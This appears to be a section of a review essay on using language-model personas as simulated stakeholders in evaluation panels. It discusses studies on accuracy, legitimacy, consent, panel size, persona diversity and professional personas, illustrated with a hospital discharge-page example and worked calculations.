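In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had experienced interviewers try using a language model in place of a human participant. Between March and June 2024, they recruited 19 qualitative researchers in the United States, 16 of whom worked in academia. Each researcher brought an anonymised transcript from a recent study, wrote a prompt describing a participant, and spent 30 to 45 minutes interviewing GPT-4-turbo in that role. The researchers wrote 44 persona prompts and collected 179 answers, which averaged more than 350 words.

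Most of the researchers were sceptical beforehand, and the first answers surprised them. One had interviewed older adults and found that the model's remarks about having little say over routines in care homes closely matched what the interviewees had said. The detail impressed others. The differences became clearer over several turns.

Real participants had often disputed the researchers' questions. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps tell drivers little about their own work, but some drivers replied that they already had all the information they needed. The model tended to accept whatever a question assumed unless the prompt told it to disagree. So if the developers of the discharge page ask how clear it is, a persona is unlikely to object that clarity is the wrong thing to ask about.

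Some knowledge emerged only once people trusted the interviewer. Occupational therapists who worked with dementia patients first gave the approved answer, that they try not to separate these patients from others. On the fourth day, they said they do separate them in many activities, although they consider it inadvisable. The researcher who interviewed them thought a model might reproduce the textbook answer but would miss such contradictions.

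The researchers also raised the issue of consent. A gig worker had been reluctant to discuss one topic, and the interviewer could tell he knew more than he was willing to say. A model will readily answer for him, and its answer may draw on posts by people who never agreed to contribute to a study.

Several researchers couldn't tell whose view an answer expressed. One who studied software that manages workers found that the model mixed a worker's perspective with benefits that mainly appeal to managers. The same fault in a patient persona could hide a disagreement between patients and the hospital. Another researcher's prompt described a low-income Latina student who had won a place at an elite university, and the answers focused on what her community lacked. When the prompt gave no background, the model described a student with ample resources and a supportive family.

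The researchers also worried that writing the persona gave them too much control, since they could keep changing the prompt until the answers matched their expectations. They feared that replacing real people with language models would damage communities' trust in researchers and make qualitative research look unnecessary.

This is good evidence of what experienced interviewers notice, but weaker evidence of how often personas fail. The researchers knew which answers came from a model and had a professional interest in the value of interviewing. Kapania and colleagues tested only one model, without additional training for the roles, and some of the complaints about bland or wordy answers may not apply to newer models. The study also isn't independent of the earlier review, because William Agnew is an author of both.

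Some of the researchers thought simulated participants could be useful for testing interview questions, training beginners, or studying groups that are unsafe to approach, such as hate groups, but the group did not agree on any of these uses. One warned that even a pilot with a model could steer a project towards issues that real participants would not have raised.

### The defence of simulation

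Defenders can accept many of these failures but argue that they aren't permanent. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) group them into five challenges they consider tractable. Simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent particular groups, and agree too readily with the user. They may also look human but come from a process unlike human thought, and they may fail in unfamiliar situations.

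In the largest test the paper cites, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with representative US samples. After adjustment for sampling error, the predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real average effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's predictions. The correlation was just as high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. However, the predictions were much less accurate for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups, and a stakeholder panel depends on such differences.

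Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave a language model each transcript in a prompt. The model predicted a person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues caution that a model could also score well on this test by giving the most common answers. The method also required interviewing every person it simulated, so it shows what a designer can gain by talking to people first.

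Anthis and colleagues suggest sometimes asking the model to forecast people's answers as an expert, instead of telling it to play a person. They expect this to reduce the model's tendency to please the user. For the discharge page, the prompt would ask how patients like this man would rate it. Nobody is likely to mistake a forecast about patients for a patient's contribution, either.

For now, Anthis and colleagues favour using simulations in pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false lead does relatively little harm. The developers might use a patient persona to find confusing questions before they recruit patients, or to list possible complaints for patients to confirm or reject. Anthis and colleagues would consider full studies without human participants only after further progress, mainly where human research is impractical or impossible.

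They think the two sides agree more on the ethics than it appears. They argue that objections that would apply even to accurate simulations, such as those based on the inherent value of participation, are aimed at replacing people entirely, which they have not seen anyone propose in the literature. That may be true of academic papers, but Kapania and colleagues mention a company, Synthetic Users, that offered user research "without the users", and Agnew and colleagues included its product in their review.

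The objection also applies more widely than the reply suggests. When Agnew and colleagues warn against "entirely turning to technological solutions", they are saying that developers should ask people whether they want to give up their role, and that question arises even if a persona takes over only part of it. If a hospital replaces its monthly patient meeting with personas but still surveys patients once a year, patients keep some role but lose most of their influence over the page.

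The empirical defence is therefore stronger than the ethical one. *From Fallback to Frontline* argues that a slightly biased model can estimate a group's average better than a few raters can. Both arguments give good reasons to keep testing whether simulations can predict what people will say, but neither shows who is entitled to make the decision.

### Personas in a student assembly

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested a use close to the one Anthis and colleagues favour, in which personas suggest points and people decide what to do with them. They ran the test at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should make its campus more sustainable. The students had signed up rather than being selected at random, and they already cared about the subject. University staff and local residents were absent.

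In a one-hour test session, four small groups of students prepared questions for a panel of experts. The students talked for the first half hour while software transcribed the discussion. GPT-4o then used the transcript to create three personas with perspectives missing from the discussion, often including a local business owner or a member of the university's facilities staff. The students chose a persona, read its objections and the points it listed as missing, and discussed whether to take up its concerns. The facilitator could also generate a question from the persona for the experts.

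The students gave the exercise an average of 6.16, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, for prompting discussion of missing perspectives. They gave the generated questions 5.42, the lowest of the reported ratings. Some groups adapted questions about the cost to small businesses, but most of the personas' questions never reached the experts, and students called some of them generic or redundant. One student said a facilities worker's perspective was valuable because such workers know where waste occurs. The persona reminded the group that this knowledge existed, but it couldn't tell them where the waste was on their own campus.

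Another student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested that it list missing points without attributing them to personas. Other students liked the biographies because they made the concerns feel real, but a vivid biography can also make an invented opinion look like a real person's testimony.

After the session, the students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. Because the students had also taken part in other discussions that day, Fulay and Roy do not attribute the change to the personas alone. They acknowledge that they ran no controlled experiment and suggest comparing the tool with ordinary role-play.

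They also acknowledge that they did not seek feedback on the results from business owners, university staff or anyone else the personas were meant to represent. The study therefore shows that the personas gave students something to discuss, but not that the personas' concerns were the right ones. The personas' disagreement also does not show that a model can contest an evaluation on its own, because the prompt required each persona to disagree with something.

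Fulay and Roy warn that organisations may put less effort into recruiting absent groups once personas are available. In this case, some of the missing people worked at the same university, so the organisers could presumably have invited a few of them.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

The objections so far mix accuracy, which is how closely a persona's output matches what the real stakeholder would have said, with legitimacy, which is whether the people a decision affects have good reason to accept how the developers reached it. Imagining a perfectly accurate persona helps separate the two, but the conclusion depends on whether the persona matches only the stakeholder's score or everything the stakeholder would say.

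| Objection | If the persona matches only the score | If it matches everything the person would say |
|---|---|---|
| It misstates the group's opinion | Answered for the score | Answered |
| It lacks unwritten knowledge | Remains | Answered |
| It cannot challenge the questions | Remains | The challenge appears, but nobody can press it |
| The person never agreed | Remains | Remains, and may become more serious |
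| The person has a right to be consulted | Remains | Remains |

A persona that said everything the daughter would say would mention the ibuprofen in the drawer, so the argument from unwritten knowledge is about the persona's accuracy. The argument is still strong in practice, because someone would have to learn about the drawer before the model could mention it, and the easiest way is to ask the daughter. The developers would also need real people to check the persona and recheck it as circumstances changed.

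Agnew and colleagues worry that researchers will draw unsound conclusions from a model whose inner workings they can't relate to their own experience. Much of this worry would also disappear if the developers somehow knew that the persona always matched the patient, because they could then safely use it to predict his reaction to a new page. They might still not understand him, but that matters more in a study of patients' lives than in a decision about one sentence.

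A persona preserves part of a stakeholder's power to contest decisions. An accurate persona would produce the daughter's demand for a phone call from a nurse, and conscientious developers might act on it. If they didn't, the persona could not take the demand further, but the real daughter could complain to the hospital or contact a newspaper.

More accurate simulation makes the problem of consent worse. If a model could reveal what the reluctant gig worker had chosen not to say, it would override that choice. A faithful simulation of someone who refuses to take part should produce no score, so it would be of little use to a developer who needs one.

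Even if model judges could predict stakeholders' views perfectly, stakeholders would still have a right to be consulted, just as predicting every ballot is not the same as holding an election. But many parts of an evaluation don't call for a vote. Patients don't need one on whether the dose on the page matches the dose in the notes. Their claim to be consulted is much stronger when the developers decide whether the page should tell a man how likely he is to die within five years, because that decision imposes someone's values on him.

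Patients can be consulted without having to score every version of the page, which would burden people who are ill. Agnew and colleagues allow that people may want to hand over the work, and propose that participants set the agenda and supervise their substitutes. A patient group could agree to weekly scoring by personas, provided that its members choose the questions, check a sample of the results and can end the arrangement. Even with imperfect personas, such a panel could have some legitimacy, which a more accurate panel set up by the developers alone might lack entirely.

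### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can judge an evaluation's legitimacy only if the report explains who was involved. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use LLM judges to answer about their work. Three of these, under the heading "Stakeholders", cover the context of use, including who is paying for the evaluation, the intended audience, and the background of the people running it. Background may include their training, nationality, race, gender or class, where these could affect the results.

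Other questions in the cards deal more directly with the people affected. Evaluators should describe how the task affects different populations, what their criteria miss and whose values the criteria reflect. They should also consider whether the evaluation is appropriate at all and what harm could come from wrong results or from decisions based on the scores. For the trial stage, Chehbouni and colleagues suggest consulting the intended audience. In the discharge example, however, that audience could be the hospital managers who decide whether to buy the system, rather than the patients who will read the page.

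None of the 45 questions is directly about whether affected people took part or could change anything. The developers could answer all of them without speaking to a patient. Developers who claim that their panel includes patients should also disclose whether any patients saw the personas, what those patients objected to, and what the developers changed as a result.

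## Whether more roles find more problems

Adding judges to a panel can make its score steadier, so that a second run would rate the page about the same. It can also reveal more distinct problems, but it doesn't always do both. For example, a pharmacist persona that only repeats the complaint about ibuprofen may steady the average without adding a new problem.

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, measured both effects with 32 personas, each with an occupation, age, region, level of expertise and personality profile. Each persona talked with a chatbot on 15 tasks covering five fields at three levels of difficulty. After every turn, the persona wrote a diary entry with a score from 0 to 1 and any strengths or problems it noticed. Jung and Na ran everything twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging GPT-5.4 and once with GLM-5 judging DeepSeek V3.2, for a total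 of 960 sessions.

In one example, the chatbot gives a generic troubleshooting guide to someone who can't get into an account. A chief technology officer persona scores the guide 0.4 because it ignores the error code she had mentioned. A student persona scores it 0.8, and his or her only complaint is that it doesn't explain the cause. The officer's complaint depends on a detail she brought to the conversation, so adding a persona to this kind of panel can change the conversation being judged as well as who judges it. That doesn't happen when every judge reads the same discharge page.

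### Reliability and discovery

Jung and Na measured the steadiness of the score with an intraclass correlation. For a panel of k judges it is roughly

reliability = T / (T + E/k)

where T is the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks and E is the rest, mostly disagreement about particular tasks. With GPT-5.4 as the chatbot, T made up 29% of the variance of a single persona's score and E about 71%. Eight personas therefore have a reliability of 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.71/8), or 0.77.

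To count distinct problems, they grouped diary entries with similar meanings and counted the groups. The count followed a power law:

distinct problems = 7.8 × N^0.69

where N is the number of personas. The next table gives the reported reliability and the number of problems that this formula predicts.

| Personas | Reliability | Distinct problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 20 |
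| 8 | 0.77 | 33 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 53 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 85 |

Doubling a panel multiplies the number of problems found by 2^0.69, or about 1.6. To find twice as many problems, a designer needs about 2.7 times as many personas. The exponent depends on how similar two entries must be to count as the same problem. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.90 across the similarity thresholds Jung and Na tried, so doubling the panel could find 1.4 to 1.9 times as many problems. The formula is also only approximate for small panels. It predicts that four personas find 2.6 times as many problems as one, but the paper reports 3.3 times as many.

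With eight personas, reliability was 82% of its value with 32, but the number of problems found was only 42% of the number found with 32. Jung and Na think this explains an old dispute in usability testing, where some researchers held that five users find most problems and others that five are far too few. A small panel may give a stable score and still miss most of the problems a larger one would find.

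A designer can't use either curve to decide when a panel is large enough. Reliability counts every disagreement about a task as noise, so it falls even when clinicians and patients have good reasons to differ. The power law never levels off, so it gives no estimate of how many problems remain. Jung and Na suggest that small panels find the critical problems first and larger ones add unusual cases, but their severity ratings fit this poorly. The share of high-impact problems should then fall as panels grow, but it was about 53% at every size. They also didn't check whether the problems were real.

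### What the personas contributed

A control experiment suggests that the list of problems grew to 85 mostly because the panel held more conversations, each of which took a slightly different course, rather than because its 32 agents had different roles. Jung and Na repeated all 15 tasks with 32 identical agents that had no persona. Reliability rose from 0.30 to 0.93, almost exactly as it had with personas, and the exponent was 0.67 instead of 0.69. The exponent describes only how fast the list grows, so two panels with the same exponent could still find different problems or different numbers of them.

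A smaller experiment compared four set-ups on three tasks, with eight agents in each.

| Set-up | Standard deviation of scores | Observations per session |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed personas | 0.087 | 13.2 |
| Simple personas | 0.160 | 9.0 |
| No persona | 0.164 | 8.6 |
| One agent repeated eight times | 0.151 | 12.8 |

Detailed personas made 47% more observations per session than simple ones. But the repeated agent made nearly as many as the detailed personas. It probably used the detailed set-up too, and if so, the differences between the eight personas account for little of the gain. That set-up included a running diary, a memory of the conversation and a changing emotional state, any of which could prompt more comments. The figures count each agent's observations in one session, not the distinct problems the eight agents found together.

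The best evidence for choosing different roles comes from comparing experts with novices. Expert personas raised problems in 114 categories, and novice personas in 60. The gap between expert and novice scores, another sign of expertise, fell from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.02 when a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the personas on three tasks. Writing "expert" in a prompt therefore seems to help only if the model has the relevant expertise.

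### What a p-value of 0.38 leaves open

Jung and Na also asked whether the personas' scores were comparable to people's. They kept data from 43 people, who held 86 conversations with GPT-5.4 on the same tasks. On average, two people's scores for a task differed by 0.201, while a person's score and a persona's score differed by 0.188. A t-test comparing these two gaps gave p = 0.379.

This p-value means that if the two gaps were really equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 38% of the time. It isn't the probability that the gaps are equal, and a higher p-value wouldn't necessarily be better evidence that they are. If the scores had been much noisier, so that the standard error of the difference was 0.05 instead of 0.014, the same difference would have given a p-value of about 0.8, even though the study would have measured the difference less precisely.

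In an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Jung and Na used a margin of 0.05. Their 90% confidence interval ran from −0.038 to 0.012, inside the margin, and the test gave p = 0.011. In the noisier version, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.08, and the test would fail. It would also have failed on the real data with a margin of 0.03.

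The result supports only the claim that a person and a persona disagree about as much as two people do. Jung and Na didn't match each persona with people of the same background, so they didn't test whether the novice personas score like novices. Agreement on scores also doesn't mean that people and personas find the same problems. When participants read the diaries, 41% said the AI had found issues they had missed, and 19% said they had found issues the AI had missed. But each participant compared one conversation with three diaries, which gave the AI an advantage.

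### More personas or more detailed ones

A designer with a limited budget can write new roles or describe the existing ones in more detail. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared descriptions of the same 20 people at four levels of detail. The shortest named only an occupation. The second added a name, age, race, gender and location, the third added facts such as income, religion and politics, and the longest added a biography of about 150 words. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, and another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer.

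Yao's main measure was the average distance in meaning between pairs of opinions, so a higher number means more varied opinions. These are the results for four of the models when each persona answered alone.

| Model | No persona | Occupation | Plus demographics | Plus social profile | Plus biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
| Gemini | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
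| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Llama | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |

Naming an occupation increased variety on all seven models, and on six of them it added more variety than all the later details combined. On Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi, adding demographics reduced variety. Yao suggests that these details may push a model towards a stereotype. Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives or raising the temperature had almost no effect, and assigning personality labels such as "analytical" produced about 37% of the gain from naming an occupation.

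People found little sign that adding demographic detail to a persona helps either. In 84 blinded comparisons, they judged the answer from the occupation-only persona broader 38% of the time and the answer from the persona with demographics broader 29% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Yao advises designers to add personas before enriching them, but the evidence is mixed. When Yao split the 20 most detailed personas into four groups of five, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. This is weaker support for adding personas than it appears, because even two random halves of the answers from a model with no persona had about 30% of their opinions unmatched, and a group of five produces fewer opinions in which to find a match. A second measure estimates how much variety two sets gain when combined. On all six models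 tested, combining two groups of personas gained slightly less than combining short and long descriptions of the same people. In an appendix, Yao calls the two approaches "on par".

These experiments measured opinions about subjects such as capitalism and gender roles. Yao acknowledges that a varied set of opinions can include irrelevant ones. None of the personas had to find a fault in anyone's work. The results are a reason to start the discharge panel with one-sentence roles and to add detail only when it brings out a problem the short version missed.

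### Finding the empty column

Before running a panel, a designer can check its coverage in a table with a row for each persona and a column for each dimension. Suppose the discharge panel already has an interpreter, and the developers add a column for tasks the family doctor must carry out, such as a blood test after a new water tablet.

| Persona | Medicines | Readability | Warning signs | Contact details | Other languages | Family doctor's tasks |
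|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | ✓ | | | | | |
| Patient | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Carer | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Interpreter | | | | | ✓ | |

The last column is empty, so the panel covers five of the six dimensions. A family doctor persona would fill it, as long as the prompt includes the ward notes.

A tick should record something the developers have seen the persona do. They could remove the blood test from a good page and run the family doctor persona on it ten times. If the persona notices the omission in six runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing it. If runs are independent, three runs would all miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4³). This is one reason Jung and Na's identical agents kept finding new problems, and why repeating a role is sometimes more useful than adding a new one.

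Even a full table gives no evidence about dimensions missing from its columns, whether those columns came from published research, as in MAJ-Eval, or from a model.

### PersonaMatrix and its index

A table of ticks doesn't show whether the personas want different things from a text. *PersonaMatrix* (Pang, Berijanian and colleagues, 2025) studied this with summaries of US civil rights cases. Its six personas are a litigator, a legal educator, a journalist, a member of the public handling their own case, an academic researcher and a policy advocate. For instance, the litigator needs exact procedural details and citations, while the journalist needs a short account in plain language.

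The researchers had a model rewrite 25 summaries by legal experts along three dimensions: from detailed to concise, from technical to accessible, and from legal procedure to human story. Each dimension had five levels, with the original at level 0 and the most extreme rewrite at level 4. GPT-5-mini wrote a scoring guide for each persona, based on the persona's name and one sentence about how they would use the summary, then scored every version. The level with the highest score was taken as that persona's preferred level for the case.

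Pang and colleagues summarise the differences in a Diversity-Coverage Index, which runs from 0 to 1. For each dimension,

index = λ × persona signal + (1 − λ) × distinctness

where λ is normally 0.5. The overall index is the average over the three dimensions. The persona signal is high when each persona is consistent from case to case but different personas prefer different levels:

persona signal = 2 × (H(all) − average H(each persona)) / (H(labels) + H(all))

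H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of choices is. It is 0 if the choices are all the same and 1 if they are split evenly between two options. H(all) is calculated from every persona's preferred levels pooled together, H(each persona) is calculated from one persona's preferred levels, and H(labels) depends only on the number of personas and their weights.

Distinctness compares each persona with a generic judge with no persona. It is the average of two distances. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of preferences are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The second is the earth mover's distance described earlier, divided here by the largest possible number of steps.

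An invented case has two personas and one dimension, which runs from technical to accessible. The litigator always prefers level 0, the member of the public always prefers level 3, and the generic judge always prefers level 1. Each persona's choices never vary, so the average H(each persona) is 0. Their pooled choices split evenly between two levels, so H(all) is 1, and H(labels) is also 1. The persona signal is 2 × (1 − 0) / (1 + 1) = 1. Neither persona ever agrees with the generic judge, so both divergences are 1. The litigator is one step out of four from the generic judge and the member of the public is two, so the scaled distances are 0.25 and 0.5, which average 0.375. Distinctness is therefore (1 + 0.375) / 2, or about 0.69, and the index is (1 + 0.69) / 2, or about 0.84.

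The index is still 0.84 if the preferences are swapped, so that the litigator wants plain language and the member of the public wants legal jargon. Pang and colleagues state that the index is independent of the evaluation's human validity, so a panel can score highly by exaggerating or reversing real differences. The index also doesn't measure coverage in the sense used in the table above, because the designer fixes the dimensions beforehand. If every summary left out the court's decision, none of the three dimensions would reflect the omission.

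In the pilot, the journalist and public personas tended to prefer level 3 for accessibility, while the legal personas preferred more technical versions. Pang and colleagues name four statistically significant differences from generic judges, all involving the journalist or the academic researcher. Six personas, three dimensions and two generic judges make 36 possible comparisons, and about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

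### Choosing personas from a pool

Software can generate hundreds of candidate personas, but the designer has to choose a few. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) represents each description as a list of numbers, as DRPE does, and measures the distances between descriptions. It then offers two rules for choosing a set of fixed size.

Thresholded coverage is meant to leave most candidates in the pool close to a chosen persona. A candidate counts as covered if it lies within a radius r of a chosen persona. The algorithm finds the smallest radius at which some set of personas covers a target share of the pool, then picks the set that covers the most candidates at that radius. Max-min dispersion instead spreads the chosen personas out by making the distance between the two closest ones as large as possible.

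In this invented pool, the seven descriptions lie on a line, so the distance between two of them is the difference between their positions.

| Candidate | Position |
|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | 0 |
| Pharmacist | 1 |
| Nurse | 2 |
| Patient | 7 |
| Carer | 8 |
| Neighbour who helps | 9 |
| Interpreter | 15 |

Suppose the panel has two seats and the target is 80% of the pool, or at least six candidates. At a radius of 0, each chosen persona covers only itself, so two personas cover two candidates. At a radius of 1, the pharmacist covers the doctor, the nurse and itself, and the carer covers the patient, the neighbour and itself. Together they cover six candidates, more than any other pair, so thresholded coverage chooses them and leaves out the interpreter.

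For two seats, max-min dispersion chooses the pair furthest apart, the doctor and the interpreter, at a distance of 15. Nobody on that panel represents the patient's household. With a third seat, the two rules choose more similar panels. Coverage adds the interpreter, and dispersion adds either the patient or the carer, since either choice leaves the closest pair 7 apart.

The same trade-off appeared in the pool that Moon and colleagues used. At one fixed radius, their coverage set covered 90% of the pool, a random set 59% and the dispersion set 0.5%. The closest pair in the dispersion set was about twice as far apart as the closest pair in the coverage set (20.98 against 10.52). Coverage suits a designer who wants typical users, although it can drop a small group such as families who need an interpreter. Dispersion is better at reaching unusual candidates, relevant or not.

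Each algorithm is guaranteed to find the best possible set by its own rule, but the rule considers only distances between descriptions. Moon and colleagues tested whether distant descriptions lead to different answers on creative tasks, such as listing uses for a tin can. A related method that writes new personas made the answers 79% more diverse than the task prompt alone. They didn't test judging, where personas with very different descriptions, such as a retired sailor and a young banker, may still miss the same problem, such as the ibuprofen.

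### Blind spots in the list of roles

Selection can't recover a role that never entered the pool. If one model proposes the roles, writes the dimensions and plays the judges, a concern that it tends to leave out may be missing from all three. Roles are easily missed, whoever draws up the list. Jung and Na's pool has a retired nurse and a medical educator but, as they acknowledge, nobody over 70 and nobody with a disability. The panel's reliability was 0.93 despite these gaps. The invented heart patient, who is 71, would have had no counterpart of his own age.

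Asking a second model for a list of roles would expose some quirks of the first model, but not omissions they share. The developers could also plant faults in good pages and see whether any persona notices them. This is a sound test, but only for the kinds of faults the developers have thought of.

A statistical estimate of what is missing has a similar weakness. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times:

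estimated total = first catch × second catch / caught both times

Suppose two panels on one model each find 20 problems, 16 of which are the same. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The panels have found 24 between them, so by this estimate one remains. The estimate excludes problems that the model never recognises, however many there are, because they can't appear on either list.

The developers need a list from outside the model. The hospital may have a log of questions that families asked by phone after earlier discharges. If the log contains ten kinds of question and the panel raised six of them, the panel's recall is 60%, and the developers know which four it missed. Someone should compile the list before seeing the personas' output, so that the output doesn't influence it.

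### A comparison with real public comments

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *DOCKET*. A US federal agency normally publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment before it issues a regulation. The researchers collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026 and built a benchmark from 558 proposals, on which people had made 43,371 distinct claims.

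The researchers asked language models how each proposed rule should change. In the persona version, they ran the model seven times, each time as a different kind of stakeholder, and pooled the results. Another model decided whether each generated claim made the same point as a claim from a person. In a blind check of 52 pairs, a human reviewer agreed with this model 87% of the time. Precision is the share of the model's claims that people also made, and recall is the share of people's claims that the model also made.

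| Model | Precision without personas | Precision with personas | Recall without personas | Recall with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

Using the seven roles raised recall of what people had said by 12 to 27 points, but precision rose by at most 2.2 points. Spangher and colleagues attribute most of the gain in recall to volume, since the persona runs wrote three to six times as many claims. The exception is Llama-3.3-70B, whose recall rose without such an increase in claims. The table has no control that pools seven runs without a persona, so we can't separate the effect of the roles from that of repetition.

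Even with seven roles, the models missed about 40% or more of the human claims. A table of personas against the sections of each rule would not have revealed this. GPT-5 with personas commented on 99% of the provisions that people had commented on, so nearly every section would have had a tick. The models commented on almost the whole proposal, while people concentrated on the few provisions that mattered most to them.

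The models omitted some kinds of claims more than others. About three-quarters of labour unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. (In the full collection, safety was the main concern in 39% of union submissions.) Procedure was the subject of 60.3% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 15.7% of people's. Arguments about what is right or fair made up 26.6% of human claims but 4.5% of the model's, and arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% and 0.8%. The model opposed a proposal outright in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% of people's. Telling a model to write as a union changed its stance and style, but it still argued mainly about procedure and cost.

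Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information more than instruction. When they gave GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other proposals, its precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, a larger gain than personas produced. However, its recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%, so the facts made its claims more relevant but didn't help it find more of what people had said.

The researchers suggest that the formal language of a proposed rule makes a model write more like lawyers and officials, whatever role it has. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, ward notes full of clinical terms might have a similar effect on a patient persona. The researchers also note that the data cover only the United States, and that the benchmark records what people said, whether or not they were right. A generated claim that matches no human comment may therefore still be a good one.

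The real comments are incomplete too, since they come only from people who knew about a proposal and had time to respond. The hospital's phone log would have the same gap. A man who started taking ibuprofen again because the page had no warning against it would not have called to ask.

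## Whether profession-based personas express the views of the profession

In the comparison with real public comments, labour union personas took a union's side but argued mainly about procedure and cost, while real unions argued mostly about safety. Many stakeholder panels use similar personas, such as a pharmacist, a lawyer or a social worker. A pharmacist persona may find real faults in a discharge page and still not judge it as pharmacists would.

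### Why designers choose occupations

Designers who want expertise have good reason to give a persona a job. "Pharmacist" directs the model towards doses and drug interactions in a way that an age or gender would not. Most of D3's jurors had occupations because each juror had to bring a particular concern to the vote. A job title also seems less likely than race or gender to invite a stereotype, and the demographic prompts described earlier often moved judges away from the views of the groups they named.

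Profession-based personas protect against stereotypes less than they appear to, because job titles carry demographic associations. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which models had to decide whom an ambiguous pronoun referred to, and often matched each job with its stereotypical gender. A model may therefore treat a "nurse" persona as a woman even if the prompt never mentions gender.

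A designer who wants nurses' opinions, and not just their knowledge, also has to assume that being a nurse predicts a person's normative views, which it may do only weakly. Suppose doctors and nurses rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it is to tell the heart patient his chance of dying within five years. Doctors average 3.4 and nurses 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen nurse would still give a higher rating than a randomly chosen doctor about 39% of the time.

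The designer must also assume that the model knows which views are common in the profession. Much of what a profession publishes is official material, such as codes of conduct and textbooks. Its members may not act on that material, as the occupational therapists' remarks about dementia patients showed.

### What a test has to compare

To find out whether a nurse persona expresses nurses' views, researchers would have to ask the persona and real nurses the same questions in the same words. The average answers are the easiest part to compare, but the comparison needs two baselines. One is the same model with no role. If real nurses, the nurse persona and the model without a role all average 3.0, adding the word "nurse" did not change the model's average. The other baseline is a group of people outside the profession, whose answers show whether nurses differ from other people on the question.

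The persona also has to reproduce the spread of answers within the profession, and its answers have to be consistent. If a nurse persona says patients should know their odds, it should give lower scores to pages that hide those odds, and this should hold across models and prompt wordings. Real nurses aren't perfectly consistent either, so they would need to both state their views and score the pages to show how much consistency to expect.

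### Who the humans were

Four relevant studies compare models with people, but only one compares a professional persona with members of its own profession. That study, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*EMNLP*, 2025), gave personality questionnaires to teacher personas and to working teachers. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues, 2026) simulated the heads of drug companies. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) compared models with laypeople and lawyers on questions of law. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared models with the public and AI practitioners on the values that should guide AI.

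| Study | Role in the prompt | Human comparison group | Persona and humans from the same profession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | A teacher | 100 working teachers | Yes, on personality only |
| Garzon-Vico and colleagues | One of 181 chief executives | 307 people from the general population | No |
| Arbel | None, or an ordinary American | Laypeople and legally trained people | No |
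| Yamani and colleagues | None | 140 AI practitioners and 607 members of the US public | No |

### Idealised teachers and virtual executives

Jiang and colleagues told 14 models to play a teacher and to rate, from 0 to 6, how well each statement in two questionnaires fitted them. One questionnaire has 60 statements and measures six general personality traits. The other has 78 statements and covers 13 traits relevant to teaching, such as composure and candour. Each model rated every statement ten times, and the researchers kept its most common rating.

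The personas described themselves as more honest, humble and composed than the real teachers did, and as less emotional. The teachers scored higher on some statements about empathy, critical reasoning and resilience. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models present an idealised teacher, and acknowledge that rating scales may encourage socially desirable answers.

Some of the contrast may come from averaging. The researchers compared each model's profile with the average of 100 teachers, and an average of people who differ looks more moderate than most of the individuals in it. Averaging wouldn't explain why the personas' errors were so flattering. Chat models might describe themselves this way in any role, but the main comparison can't test that because it doesn't include the same models without the teacher role.

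Personality is also different from a normative view. Two equally candid teachers can disagree about whether to report a colleague. The researchers wrote 88 dilemmas about teaching, including conflicts between loyalty to colleagues and the school's norms, but they gave these only to the models, so the study doesn't show whether the personas would decide as teachers do.

Garzon-Vico and colleagues gave their virtual executives much more than a job title. They collected interviews, news articles and annual reports for real heads of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Software then scored each person's language from 0 to 10 on five moral concerns, or foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For 25 of the executives, the researchers built four versions of the persona: one with only biographical details, including professional experience; one with only the texts; one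 with the biography and the moral scores; and one with the texts and the scores.

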